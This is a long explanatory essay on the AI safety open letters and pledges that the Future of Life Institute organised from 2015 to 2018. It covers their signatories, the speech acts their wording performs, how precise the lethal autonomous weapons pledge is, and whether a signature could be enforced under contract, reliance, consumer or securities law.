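# How binding were the AI safety open letters and pledges of 2015 to 2018?

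## What were these letters and pledges, and who signed them?

Between January 2015 and July 2018, thousands of artificial intelligence (AI) researchers signed short public statements about how to develop AI and what to refuse to build with it. Company founders, academics from other fields and many members of the public also signed. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US non-profit founded in 2014 to steer powerful new technologies away from large-scale harm, organised most of these statements and keeps the lists of signatories. The three main ones are an open letter of January 2015 on research priorities, a list of 23 principles from a conference at Asilomar, California, in January 2017, and a pledge of July 2018 against lethal autonomous weapons, meaning weapons that select and attack human targets without human intervention. Two more letters and a boycott, all about such weapons, came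 between the first and last of these.

*Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) treats the statements as political organising by a profession, with researchers using them to press their governments, their employers and one another. This reading is useful because the texts differ a good deal in whom the signatories were pressing.

### The two letters of 2015

The 2015 letter came out of the Future of Life Institute's first conference, held from 2 to 5 January 2015 in San Juan, Puerto Rico. The organisers kept the press out and barred anyone from sharing a speaker's remarks without permission, according to the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015). They wanted participants to identify research that would help society benefit from AI while avoiding its pitfalls. The scientific committee included the three founders of DeepMind, Google's British AI laboratory, along with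 senior researchers from Google and Microsoft and several prominent academics. Some of the people who planned the meeting were also among the letter's first signatories.

FLI published the letter on 11 January, as Galef announced in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (2015). A little over 70 people had signed it that day, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) from Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which had helped to pay for the conference. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the field's standard textbook, heads the list. Other early signatories include Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, the deep learning researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk. Nearly 7,000 people had signed by the time *AI Magazine* reprinted the letter that winter as *Research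 Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The magazine's editor noted that they described themselves as computer scientists and engineers, but also as students, artists, filmmakers and health-care professionals.

The Future of Life Institute's (FLI) *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) has no addressee. The signatories "recommend expanded research" and do not say who should do it or pay for it. But Musk gave FLI $10 million for such research the same month, as Galef (2015) reported in *January 2015 Newsletter*.

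The second letter followed on 28 July 2015. Russell and Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, announced it in Buenos Aires at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), one of the field's main gatherings. FLI had a smaller part this time. Its president, Tegmark, wrote in *Open letter on AI weapons* (2015) only that FLI had "helped organize" the letter, and FLI's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) lists its jobs as hosting, checking signatures and managing the list.

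The signatories wanted a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control" but did not say who should impose it. The letter does not mention the United Nations, but the press release, which survives as Robohub's *World's leading AI and Robotics researchers join forces to call for ban* (2015), presents the letter as an effort to urge the UN to support a ban. States had been discussing these weapons at the UN under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms.

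According to the press release, over 1,000 AI and robotics researchers had signed at launch, along with nearly 1,000 others, including Hawking, Musk and the linguist Noam Chomsky. About a day later, Tegmark reported over 1,700 researchers and over 11,000 others, so researchers' share of the signatories had fallen from about half to roughly 13%.

### How FLI and its guests wrote the Asilomar principles

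The Future of Life Institute (FLI) held its second AI conference at Asilomar in early January 2017. About 150 people came, according to *Tech Leaders establish 23 Principles for ensuring Beneficial A.I* (2017) from IIIM, an Icelandic AI institute whose director attended. The organisers wanted to find out whether the AI community shared any vision for the technology, and FLI's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how they went about it.

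The organisers began drafting the principles before the Asilomar conference. They read existing reports on the opportunities and threats of AI, compiled a long list of the views in them on how to manage it, and shortened the list by looking for overlaps and possible simplifications. Then they surveyed the people who were coming, asked for improvements and additions, and revised the list heavily. At Asilomar, small groups went through the draft and wrote detailed comments, which led to several new principles, better versions of old ones, and in a few cases competing versions of the same principle. In a final survey, the organisers asked all the attendees how far they supported each version. They kept 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of the participants.

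The 90% figure describes support for each principle separately among conference participants, who were not a sample of the field. It does not establish that nine in ten attendees backed the whole list, which is what people went on to sign. If a different tenth of the participants had rejected each principle, ten principles would have been enough for everyone to have rejected something, though the real dissenters surely overlapped far more than that. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, signed the list although one item bothered him. He agreed that researchers should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI, but he disliked what he took to be the hint that superhuman AI was close.

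The finished list in the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) has five principles on research, thirteen on ethics and values and five on longer-term issues. Like the 2015 letter, it has no addressee. FLI opened it for signature in January 2017, but the exact day is unclear. IIIM said it appeared online in early February, but that cannot be right, because the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference* (2017) reported over 1,500 signatories on 31 January. A later, undated tally on FLI's site lists 1,200 AI and robotics researchers and 2,342 others, so about a third were specialists, a much larger share than the weapons letter had after its first day.

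### The founders' letter and the 2018 pledge

Walsh was also a key organiser of the next letter, and this time he approached companies. He released it on 21 August 2017 at the opening of IJCAI in Melbourne, signed by 116 founders of robotics and AI firms from 26 countries, according to a university press release, the Future of Life Institute's *Killer robots* (2017). Four days later, 126 founders from 28 countries had signed, according to *Company founders demand UN action on killer robots* by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental groups that wants a ban. The signatories included Musk, Bengio, Hinton and two of DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman.

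Unlike its predecessors, the Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017) is addressed to a specific group, the states that are parties to the convention (CCW). Its signatories welcomed those states' decision to set up a group of experts on autonomous weapons, offered technical advice, and asked them to find a way to prevent an arms race. The group was due to meet for the first time on the day the letter was launched, but the meeting did not take place because a few states had not paid their contributions.

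In April 2018 Walsh organised a boycott of the South Korean university KAIST over its work with an arms company. More than 50 researchers from 30 countries signed the *Open Letter to Professor Sung-Chul Shin, President of KAIST* (2018).

FLI organised the 2018 pledge, with Walsh again a key figure, and Tegmark announced it on 18 July 2018 at IJCAI in Stockholm. Over 160 companies and organisations from 36 countries and 2,400 individuals from 90 countries had signed it at launch (Conn, 2018, *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge*). The signatories called on governments to create laws and norms against lethal autonomous weapons, and asked companies, leaders and other individuals to join them in pledging not to be involved with such weapons.

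The Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* was the only one of FLI's texts on AI from these years for which the organisers advertised organisations as signatories in their own right. Google DeepMind is at the top of the list, followed by research institutes, robotics firms and University College London. Google as a company is absent, although Jeff Dean, who led its AI research, signed as an individual, as did dozens of its engineers. Microsoft, Facebook, Amazon and OpenAI are also absent. Further down are the Sisters of St. Francis, the California Transhumanist Party, a few firms that appear twice, and one organisation whose entire entry is the word "founder". FLI seems to have taken many of the entries more or less as people typed them.

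### Dates and totals

Most of the dates in *FLI Open Letters*, the Future of Life Institute's index of its letters, differ from the dates of announcement, presumably because they record some other event in the web page's history. The date given for the 2018 pledge is six weeks before its launch, and the date for the 2015 letter is more than nine months after its launch. The index also has the latest signature totals.

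| Text | Announced | Date on FLI's site | Signatures, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 letter | 11 January 2015 | 28 October 2015 | 11,251 |
| Letter on autonomous weapons | 28 July 2015 | 9 February 2016 | 34,378 |
| Asilomar principles | January 2017 | 11 August 2017 | 5,720 |
| Founders' letter to the UN | 21 August 2017 | 20 August 2017 | 110 |
| 2018 pledge | 18 July 2018 | 6 June 2018 | 5,218 |

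The counter on the founders' letter probably counts entries rather than people, since FLI's list often puts two or three founders of one company on a single line. That would explain why the letter seems to have lost signatories since its launch.

Publicity and timing probably explain the differences among the other signature counts at least as much as content does. The July 2015 letter, whose signatories wanted somebody else to act, has more than six times as many names as the pledge, whose signatories made a promise about their own conduct. But the Asilomar principles, which required no particular act from anyone, have barely more names than the pledge.

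The totals are also a poor guide to how many separate people took part, because some people signed more than one text. Musk, Hassabis and Russell signed all five in the table.

### Letter, principles, pledge

An open letter is a text that its signatories publish for anyone to read, even if they address it to someone in particular. By signing, they say that they agree with a statement or want something done, usually by someone else. In August 2017, for example, the signatories wanted the states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) to act.

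A set of principles lists standards for how things ought to be. One of the Asilomar principles is that AI systems "should be safe and secure throughout their operational lifetime". A signatory endorses that standard, but it does not specify who has to do what.

A pledge is a promise made in the first person. The signatories of the 2018 pledge declared that "we will neither participate in nor support" certain activities, and anyone who signs it makes the same promise.

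FLI did not distinguish between the three, and files all the texts under "open letters". On the form beneath the Asilomar principles, it invites visitors to show their support "for this open letter", and on the form beneath the pledge, it invites them to add a name "to express your support". So visitors made a promise in much the same way as they endorsed a list of ideals.

### Committing, signalling and building a norm

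A signed statement can do at least three things, and it can do any of them without the others.

Signing a letter or pledge can commit the signatory. A commitment is a statement that gives the person making it a new reason to act in a certain way. Someone who tells a friend "I'll drive you to the airport on Friday" now has a reason to get up at five, and the friend can fairly complain if they don't show up. How much a commitment changes depends on what the person would have done anyway. The Sisters of St. Francis gave up very little when they promised not to manufacture autonomous weapons, while a robotics company with military customers might give up a good deal by making the same promise.

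It can also be a signal, an act from which others can learn something about the actor's beliefs or intentions, whether or not it binds the actor. A shopkeeper who puts a candidate's poster in her window lets passers-by know how she will probably vote. She can still change her mind in the polling booth, but the poster was informative when she put it up.

A letter or pledge can also help build a norm, a shared expectation about how members of a group should behave. In many offices, people expect one another to wash their own cups. Nobody has promised to do so, but a newcomer who leaves dirty cups in the sink soon gets disapproving looks. A notice above the sink signed by twenty people might start such an expectation, which would then spread to colleagues who never signed.

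At one time or another, FLI's people had commitments, norms and signals to governments in mind. At the launch of the pledge, Tegmark was excited to see AI leaders "shifting from talk to action", a claim about commitment, and in the same statement he spoke of stigmatising the abuse of AI, a hope about norms. Conn added that the signatories wanted to encourage lawmakers to reach an international agreement, which required the pledge to work as a signal to governments. The organisers were more modest about the Asilomar principles. In the Future of Life Institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017), they hoped for "material for vigorous discussion" and "aspirational goals". Walsh, a signatory, called the list "just a start" in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI February, 2017 Newsletter* (2017).

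## What did the wording ask of a signatory?

Of the three main texts, only the 2018 pledge contains a promise, but it leaves much unclear, including what counts as supporting a weapon and whether a chief executive who signs also commits the company.

### Asserting, urging and promising

In *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*, the philosopher John Searle sorted the things people do with words into five classes, mainly by their purpose. Three matter here. A speaker who asserts something ("it is raining") vouches for its truth. A speaker who issues a directive ("could you close the window?") tries to get somebody else to act. A speaker who makes a commissive, most obviously a promise, commits to a future course of action. Searle took the term "commissive" from the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin, whose examples include pledging.

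A sentence can commit its speaker to an action without a special verb such as "promise". Saarland University's *Searle's Classification of Speech Acts* lists "I'm going to Paris tomorrow" as a commissive. The word "pledge" in a title also doesn't show that the text contains a promise.

Searle illustrated the difference with a story from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man goes round a supermarket with a shopping list from his wife, while a detective follows him and writes down everything he takes. Their lists should match when they leave. If the detective realises at home that he wrote "bacon" when the man took pork chops, he can correct his list. But if the man was supposed to buy bacon and comes home with pork chops, crossing out "bacon" won't correct his mistake.

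The 2015 letter asserted that AI research was making steady progress, and a signatory who later decided this was false could simply change their mind. The 2018 pledge was a promise about the signatory's own conduct, so anyone who signed it and then designed an autonomous weapon would have broken their word, even if their opinion of such weapons had changed.

### The 2015 letter, and the promise reporters found in it

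Most of the 2015 letter consists of assertions. In the text on the Future of Life Institute's site, the signatories state that there is a broad consensus that AI research is progressing steadily, that its impact on society is likely to increase, and that research on making AI robust and beneficial is important and timely. They recommend only that more of this research be done, and attach a document with examples of what it might include. The closest they come to a demand is "our AI systems must do what we want them to do", which is a requirement on the systems rather than on the signatories.

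The wording contains no promise. An AI researcher who recommended this work to the field and then did none of it might look half-hearted, but would not have broken a promise.

Several reporters still described the letter as a promise. The BBC News headline *Experts pledge to rein in AI research* is wrong, because the signatories pledged nothing and wanted research to expand. Statt (2015) wrote in CNET's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines* that the letter "pledges to safely and carefully coordinate progress in the field". Gorey (2015) wrote in *Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking sign deal* that the signatories were promising that AI wouldn't end humanity, and that FLI wanted more regulation, which the letter does not mention.

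Some accounts described the letter accurately. The University of Washington's *UW's Calo, Weld advocate research for 'robust, beneficial' artificial intelligence* (2015), about two of the university's academics who signed, describes the text as a letter calling for research. Galef, announcing the letter for FLI, wrote that the researchers were "arguing" that such research was timely. Galef also listed the BBC and CNET as sample media coverage, without correcting either.

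Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) called the BBC headline a "falsehood" and pointed out that neither the BBC nor CNET had quoted anyone who worked on the letter. Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who had contributed to it, told the magazine that the letter was meant to calm the press's fears of superintelligence and to raise nearer problems, such as systems that reach their goals in ways nobody anticipated. Viktoriya Krakovna, one of FLI's founders, said the organisers wanted to show that AI researchers were responsible people trying to build beneficial machines. Neither aim required anyone to promise anything, though a reporter in a hurry could have taken "responsible people" to mean people who had made a commitment.

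### "Should" and "must" at Asilomar

Nineteen of the 23 principles on the Future of Life Institute's list contain the word "should" and three contain "must". The remaining one describes the designers and builders of advanced AI as "stakeholders in the moral implications" of its use, with a responsibility to shape those implications.

Under the three principles that use "must", the use of AI on personal data must not unreasonably curtail liberty, people must plan for the risks of AI, especially catastrophic ones, and systems that improve or copy themselves must be subject to "strict safety and control measures". Searle treated the strength of an utterance as separate from its purpose. "I insist that we go to the movies" is stronger than "I suggest we go to the movies", but both are attempts to get someone to come along. In the same way, "must" makes a principle firmer than "should" does without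 turning it into a promise.

Only four of the principles specify who should act. Teams developing AI should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, designers and builders have the responsibility just mentioned, humans should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI, and "we" should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI. The last of these, on "capability caution", is the only one in which the signatories state what they themselves should do, and it concerns their assumptions. The other principles don't specify who should act. For example, one calls for the prosperity created by AI to be shared, but doesn't specify who should share it.

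The principle that an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons "should be avoided" had no "operational form", Dan Weld said in the Future of Life Institute's *Dan Weld Interview*. A race takes at least two, and he expected each side to deny that it was racing and tell the other to relax while making its own weapons more accurate. "So what force does the principle have?" he asked. The 2018 pledge avoids this problem, because one person can refuse to build a weapon whatever everyone else does.

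An endorsement binds the people whom the principle covers, but only weakly. If the head of an AI team publicly agrees that such teams should not cut corners on safety, and then cuts corners, her colleagues can fairly call her a hypocrite. But unlike someone who breaks a promise, she can reply that she no longer agrees with the principle. She could also dispute whether she had breached it, since many of the principles have qualifications such as "where applicable and feasible" or "commensurate". Compliance is probably easiest to check for the principle on courts, which calls for any autonomous system involved in judicial decisions to provide an explanation that a competent human authority can audit.

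Some signatories said openly that they expected little. The philosopher Susan Schneider told Conn (2017), in *Susan Schneider Interview*, that the principle on cooperation, trust and transparency among researchers was "a nice ideal", which some organisations, including governments, might not follow. She still thought it important to set out the guidelines.

Weld was "a little bit torn" about signing. He had concerns about the wording of many principles and thought some were much more important than others, which a flat list did not reflect. He signed because he agreed with their overall spirit. The capability caution principle made him uneasy because it drew attention to superhuman AI and away from job losses and terrorism, which worried him far more. He asked "How could I disagree?" about the principle on catastrophic and existential risks, but then explained that he didn't think people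 should spend much time on existential risk.

A reader who sees Weld's name under the list can't tell that he had doubts about several of the items. Such doubts do little to weaken an endorsement, which can be partial, but they would weaken a promise more. Someone who pledged not to build autonomous weapons, but said in an interview that they had reservations about including the smaller ones, would have made a different promise from everyone else.

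### What the signatories of the 2018 pledge promised

The pledge contains all three kinds of speech act. In the text that the Future of Life Institute hosts, the signatories assert that autonomous weapons would be dangerously destabilising, and their appeals to governments and to other possible signatories are directives. Between the two appeals, the signatories promise that they will "neither participate in nor support" anyone's efforts to develop, make, trade in or use lethal autonomous weapons.

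"Participate in" is the easier of the two verbs to interpret. An engineer who writes targeting software for such a weapon participates, as does the manufacturer who builds it, the dealer who sells it and the soldier who sends it out. "Support" presumably covers more, but it isn't clear how much more. A broad reading would include anyone who pays taxes to a government that buys these weapons, or who publishes a vision algorithm that an arms company later picks up, and hardly anyone could keep that promise. A more moderate reading would cover people who knowingly provide money, parts, computing power or advice. The signatories did not define the word or mention knowledge or intent, so each of them has to decide what counts as support.

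*World's Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Pledge* (Common Dreams, 2018) quotes Lucy Suchman, a Lancaster University professor who signed, on what she would do as a developer. She would track the later uses of her technologies and speak out against using them to automate target recognition. She would also refuse to advise on, or directly help with, building them into an autonomous weapon. Tracking later uses goes beyond the pledge, which does not require it. Her refusal to help may be narrower than the pledge's word "support", which could also cover indirect help.

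The phrase "lethal autonomous weapons" is also imprecise. The pledge describes them only in passing, as weapons "selecting and engaging targets without human intervention". Conn's launch statement defines them more specifically as weapons that can identify, target and kill a person, where "no person makes the final decision to authorize lethal force". Conn excluded the drones then in use, because humans controlled them, and systems that only defend against other weapons, because "lethal" implies killing a human.

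These descriptions do not always match. Suppose a system picks out a person and fires after thirty seconds unless an operator presses a stop button. Nobody has authorised the killing, so the system is a lethal autonomous weapon by Conn's definition, but its manufacturer could argue that the stop button provides for human intervention. Conn's definition is good evidence of what the organisers meant, but it isn't part of the text that people signed, and someone who signs on the web page today may never see it.

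Under either description, the signatories could still work on much military AI. ITPro's *Tech pioneers vow not to develop AI-controlled weapons* says in its subheading that signatories "don't rule out use of AI in weaponry altogether". For example, the promise doesn't cover a missile that steers itself to a building that a pilot has chosen.

### How long it lasts, and to whom the signatories owe it

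The signatories set no end date. Meyer (2018), in *Top AI Researchers—Including Elon Musk—Pledge to Never, Ever Help Anyone*, took them to have promised for all time, and Conn also wrote of "vowing never to develop them". The word "never" appears in the pledge's sentence about delegating the decision to kill, which is a claim about what is right. The promise itself is in the plain future tense, and "we will not", with no date attached, most naturally means indefinitely.

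One clause complicates this. After calling for strong international norms, regulations and laws, the signatories continue: "These currently being absent, we opt to hold ourselves to a high standard". Perhaps they meant the promise as a stopgap that would lapse once the laws existed. Some sentences of this form work that way. If a father says "The babysitter being ill, I'll stay in with the children," nobody expects him to stay in every evening after she recovers. Others make a promise that still holds after the circumstances change. If he says "There being no lock on your diary, I promise not to read it," his daughter would still expect him not to read it after she had bought a lock.

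The 2018 Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge seems to bind its signatories even after a treaty is in place. They refuse to take part because they think it is wrong and dangerous to let machines decide to kill people, and a treaty would not make it any less wrong. The pledge also does not say that they will refuse only until there is a treaty.

In a country with a strong law against these weapons, the two readings would have much the same effect, because the law would forbid what the signatories had promised not to do. They would differ for a signatory whose government stayed outside a treaty or joined one that banned less than the pledge does. On the stopgap reading, somebody would also have to decide when the norms had become "strong". Nobody had to make that decision in the pledge's first eight years. In September 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, ministers and UN officials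 were still calling on states to begin negotiating a legally binding instrument.

A promise usually has a recipient, who can object if the promiser breaks it and can also waive it. Searle marked the "you" in sentences like "I promise you that I will pay" as optional, and the signatories of the pledge left it out. They wrote of holding "ourselves" to a standard. If they owe the promise only to themselves, they can drop it without wronging anyone, as with a New Year's resolution. If they owe it to one another, as "join us in this pledge" suggests, any signatory could object when another breaks it. But they also published the pledge, and so invited everyone else to rely on it. The public therefore seems to have at least as good a claim as the other signatories, although no single member of the public could release anyone from the promise.

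### Signing for a company

The Future of Life Institute listed organisations and individuals separately. Elon Musk appears among the individuals with his titles at SpaceX and Tesla, but neither company is among the organisations. Ryan Gariepy and his firm, Clearpath Robotics, both signed, as did Marek Rosa and GoodAI, and Reza Zadeh and Matroid. These firms would not have needed to sign separately if a chief executive's signature had been enough to commit them. The titles most likely just identify the person, as they do on most petitions.

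A chief executive's personal promise has some effect on the company. Musk can't approve a SpaceX contract to build lethal autonomous weapons without breaking his word, because he would be participating in their development. But his promise would not bind a board that overruled him or a successor who had never signed. An engineer's promise has even less effect on the employer. If the Google engineers who signed decline the work, Google can give it to someone else.

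Google DeepMind signed as an organisation, but its parent companies, Google and Alphabet, did not. A subsidiary ordinarily has no authority to make promises for its owner, so the promise covers only what DeepMind does. But "support" may cover a lot of what DeepMind does. Suppose DeepMind develops a model and Google sells it to a customer who builds it into an autonomous weapon. On the moderate reading of "support", DeepMind has broken its promise if it knew about the sale and went along with it. But Google owns DeepMind and can probably sell the model without DeepMind's agreement. Google's 2026 agreement with the Pentagon made this case at least much less hypothetical.

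### An engineer at a cloud company

Suppose a machine learning engineer signed the pledge in 2018 and now works for a cloud company that didn't. The company sells a defence ministry a model that ranks people by how likely they are to be enemy fighters. An officer approves or rejects each name at the top of the ranking, and armed drones attack the people he approves. The engineer's manager asks her to make the ranking more accurate. Has she promised to refuse?

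She probably wouldn't break the promise, as worded, by working on this system. The officer makes the final decision, so the system is not a lethal autonomous weapon by Conn's definition, and it doesn't select and engage targets without human intervention either. The promise covers only lethal autonomous weapons, so how much she contributes to this system doesn't matter.

The answer is less clear if the officer has ten seconds for each name and approves nearly all of them. A human does intervene, but the model's output largely determines who is targeted. The signatories objected to machines making life-taking decisions "for which others – or nobody – will be culpable". If the officer has no means of judging the names, it is hard to hold him responsible for the deaths, which is what the signatories were worried about. A scrupulous engineer might refuse the work for that reason, but a less scrupulous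 one could argue that the wording permits it because an officer approves every strike.

Now suppose the ministry removes the officer and sends the top names straight to the drones. The system has become a lethal autonomous weapon without any change to the model. The engineer kept her promise while she was improving the ranking, but her work is now part of the kind of weapon she promised not to help develop. If she keeps maintaining the model, she is participating. The meaning of "support" determines whether she would also break her promise by moving to the team that runs the data centres for all the company's customers, or by simply staying at the company.

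Suchman's version of the commitment would have affected her much earlier. The ranking model automates target recognition, and Suchman pledged to speak out against that use of her technologies, with no exception for systems in which a human approves the strikes.

### Obligation, precision and delegation

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000), an international relations paper mainly about agreements between states, uses three dimensions to describe how close a text comes to being law. Obligation is the degree to which a rule legally binds the parties. Precision is how clearly the rule defines the conduct it requires or forbids. Delegation is how far the parties have authorized someone else to interpret and apply the rule and to settle disputes about it.

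An American statute that caps emissions of a pollutant rates high on all three. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a Cold War accord on security and cooperation in Europe, was moderately precise, but its signatories explicitly ruled out legal force and delegated little authority. FLI's three texts rate roughly as follows.

| Text | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 letter | Low: a recommendation | Very low: no way to tell whether a signatory has complied | None |
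| Asilomar principles | Low: norms from people with no power to make law | Low: mostly general standards | None |
| 2018 pledge | Low in law, although the wording is unconditional | Moderate for building or selling the weapons, low for "support" | None |

All three texts are one step from the bottom of Abbott and colleagues' scale of obligation, alongside recommendations and norms whose makers have no authority to make law. The lowest step is for texts like the Helsinki Final Act, whose parties expressly deny any intention to be legally bound. FLI's texts contain no such denial, probably because nobody thought to include one. The pledge is unusual only in its firm wording. Abbott and colleagues found that many UN General Assembly declarations also set out firm duties, although the assembly has no formal power to legislate. Whether a court might still enforce a signature is a separate question.

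The lack of delegation makes the pledge's vagueness matter more, because nobody has the authority to work out in detail what it requires. The original European competition rules were also mostly vague, but the European courts and the Commission gradually built a detailed body of law around them. Without an authority like this, as Abbott and colleagues observe, the people whose behaviour a vague norm is supposed to govern usually end up interpreting it themselves. The engineer at the cloud company has to decide what "support" means, and her job may depend on the answer.

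But the scale measures a rule's form, not its effect, and a vague rule can sometimes restrain people more than a precise one. Abbott and colleagues imagine drivers who normally go 50 miles per hour and take "slowly" to mean ten miles per hour less. A "drive slowly" sign would bring them down to 40, while a speed limit of 55 would make no difference. Likewise, an engineer who takes "support" seriously may turn down work that a carefully drafted clause would have allowed.

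## Could a signature be enforced in law?

A signature probably could not be enforced in law. The 2018 pledge is the strongest candidate because it is the only one of the three texts that contains a promise, but anyone trying to hold a signatory to it would have trouble under every likely branch of the law. No well-known case exists of anyone asking a court or regulator to enforce any of the three, though a small claim or an unsuccessful complaint could easily have gone unnoticed.

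Suppose a drone company signed the pledge in 2018 and in 2027 starts selling a drone that picks out people and kills them without human intervention. The company has plainly broken its word, however "support" is interpreted. Who could sue it, and for what, depends partly on the country, but American law matters most because FLI and the closest comparable disputes are American.

### Contract

A promise usually becomes a contract when one side makes an offer, the other accepts it, and each gives the other something in return. Lawyers call what each side gives "consideration", and it can be money, work or another promise.

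A promise published to the whole world can be a legal offer. In the 1890s the Carbolic Smoke Ball Company advertised that it would pay £100 to anyone who caught influenza after using its smoke ball as directed. Louisa Carlill used one, caught influenza and sued. In December 1892 the English Court of Appeal ruled that the advertisement was an offer, that she had accepted it by using the smoke ball, and that the company owed her the money. The company had also advertised a £1,000 bank deposit as proof of its sincerity, which counted against it.

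The signatories of the pledge asked others to join them but offered nothing in return. The drone company promised not to build the weapons and asked for nothing in exchange, so its promise is more like a promise to give a gift, which courts don't generally enforce.

A claimant could reply that the signatories exchanged promises. If two neighbours each promise to pay half the cost of a fence, each promise is consideration for the other, because each neighbour promises only in return for the other's promise. The drone company's promise, however, didn't depend on anyone else's, and the first people to sign could not have known who would follow. The argument would be much stronger if the signatories had written that each was promising in return for the same promise from the rest.

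English courts also require the parties to have intended a legal relationship, although they usually presume this in business dealings. American courts are less strict. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a summary of American contract law that judges often follow, people can make a contract without thinking about the law, but a clear sign that they did not want legal consequences may prevent one. The pledge's signatories gave no such sign. Still, a judge would notice that visitors to the Future of Life Institute's page add their names to express their "support", and that nobody signs as the other party.

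Even a claimant who proved a contract existed might not get much. Courts normally award enough money to put the claimant where they would have been if the other side had kept its promise, and another signatory is unlikely to have lost any money because of the drone. A court could order the company to stop selling it, but judges treat such orders as exceptional.

### Promises that people rely on

American courts sometimes enforce a promise for which nobody gave anything in return, under a doctrine called promissory estoppel. Under section 90 of the *Restatement*, such a promise is binding if the promiser should reasonably have expected it to make someone act or hold back, if it did, and if enforcement is the only way to avoid injustice.

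An example is *Ricketts v. Scothorn*, a Nebraska case from 1898. A grandfather gave his granddaughter a written promise of $2,000 so that she wouldn't have to work, and she left her job as a bookkeeper. He died without paying most of it. She had given him nothing in return for the promise, but the court made his estate pay because she had relied on it when she gave up her job.

The best claimant against the drone company might be an engineer who turned down a better-paid job elsewhere because the company had signed the pledge. She would have to prove that this was her reason, and that it was sensible to choose an employer because of a sentence on a non-profit's website. If she succeeded, she would probably get some lost pay. Section 90 allows a court to limit the remedy "as justice requires", and paying one engineer would not stop the company from selling the drone.

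Most other people did not act in reliance on the promise. A member of the public who felt safer in 2018 has been let down, but has no loss that a court would recognise. Section 90 makes an exception for promises to give to charity, which can bind without proof of reliance. FLI is a charity, but the signatories did not promise to give it anything.

Patent pledges are a better model of how a promise to the whole world could bind. A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from using an invention, and some owners publicly promise not to enforce that right, or to enforce it only on certain terms. In June 2014, for example, Musk announced on Tesla's website that the company would not start patent lawsuits against anyone who used its technology in good faith. If Tesla then sued a rival that had built a car around one of Tesla's patents, the rival could show that it had spent money because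 of the promise, as Tesla must have expected somebody to do. The court would also only have to reject Tesla's claim.

Jorge Contreras, a law professor at the University of Utah, found that existing law fits patent pledges badly. In *A Market Reliance Theory for FRAND Commitments and Other Patent Pledges* (2015), he pointed out that a firm may benefit from a pledge it never read, since a whole industry can settle on a technology because the patent owner promised to keep it available. He proposed that courts presume a firm relied on the pledge unless the patent owner can disprove it. This is not a settled rule, but American courts already do something similar in securities cases, where they can presume that investors relied on a company's public statements because those statements affect the share price.

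It would not help much with autonomous weapons even if every court adopted it. Manufacturers build products expecting that a patent owner won't sue, but hardly any business depends on a drone company not making weapons. The closest equivalent is a competitor that turned down a military contract because it thought the drone company would do the same. If that competitor had also signed the pledge, it had already promised to turn the contract down whatever anyone else did, so it would struggle to show that it lost the contract by relying on the drone company.

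### Misleading consumers

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that breaks a public promise, even without a contract. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices.

Law firms discussed this power in 2023, when seven leading AI companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) found no enforcement terms in the announcement, but warned that companies that broke their commitments could face action under section 5. The FTC had already treated some broken public promises as deceptive. Kelley Drye's *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just Voluntary* noted that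 some of the companies had repeated the commitments on their own websites.

This matters for the pledge because a signature on FLI's website has little to do with anything a consumer buys. But if the drone company also sold camera drones to hobbyists and put "We signed the pledge against killer robots" on the box, some customers would choose its drones for that reason, much as others choose fair-trade coffee. If the company left the words on the box after it started selling the weapon, the FTC would have a decent case.

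But section 5 would only stop the company from deceiving its customers. It could print new boxes that don't mention the pledge and still make the weapon. Customers could not sue under section 5 themselves, because only the FTC can enforce it. They would have to use state consumer protection laws, which often require proof of a loss.

Consumer protection law mostly doesn't apply to individual signatories. A professor who signed the pledge and then helped design a weapon might deserve criticism from her colleagues, but she usually won't have sold anything to a consumer.

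### Misleading investors

In the United States, investors who relied on a company's false statement of fact and lost money can sue if the statement was important to investors and the company made it knowingly or recklessly. Two federal appeals courts have rejected shareholders' attempts to use this law against companies that violated their own codes of ethics.

Hewlett-Packard promoted high ethical standards while its chief executive, Mark Hurd, was breaking them. He resigned in 2010 after an investigation into his relationship with a contractor found that he had submitted inaccurate expense reports, and the share price fell. In *Retail Wholesale v. Hewlett-Packard* (2017), the Ninth Circuit ruled that the company's code of ethics was "inherently aspirational". It set out how the company wanted people to behave and was not a factual claim that everyone did. If a code counted as a factual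 claim, a company would risk a securities lawsuit whenever somebody broke it, and would be safer without a code.

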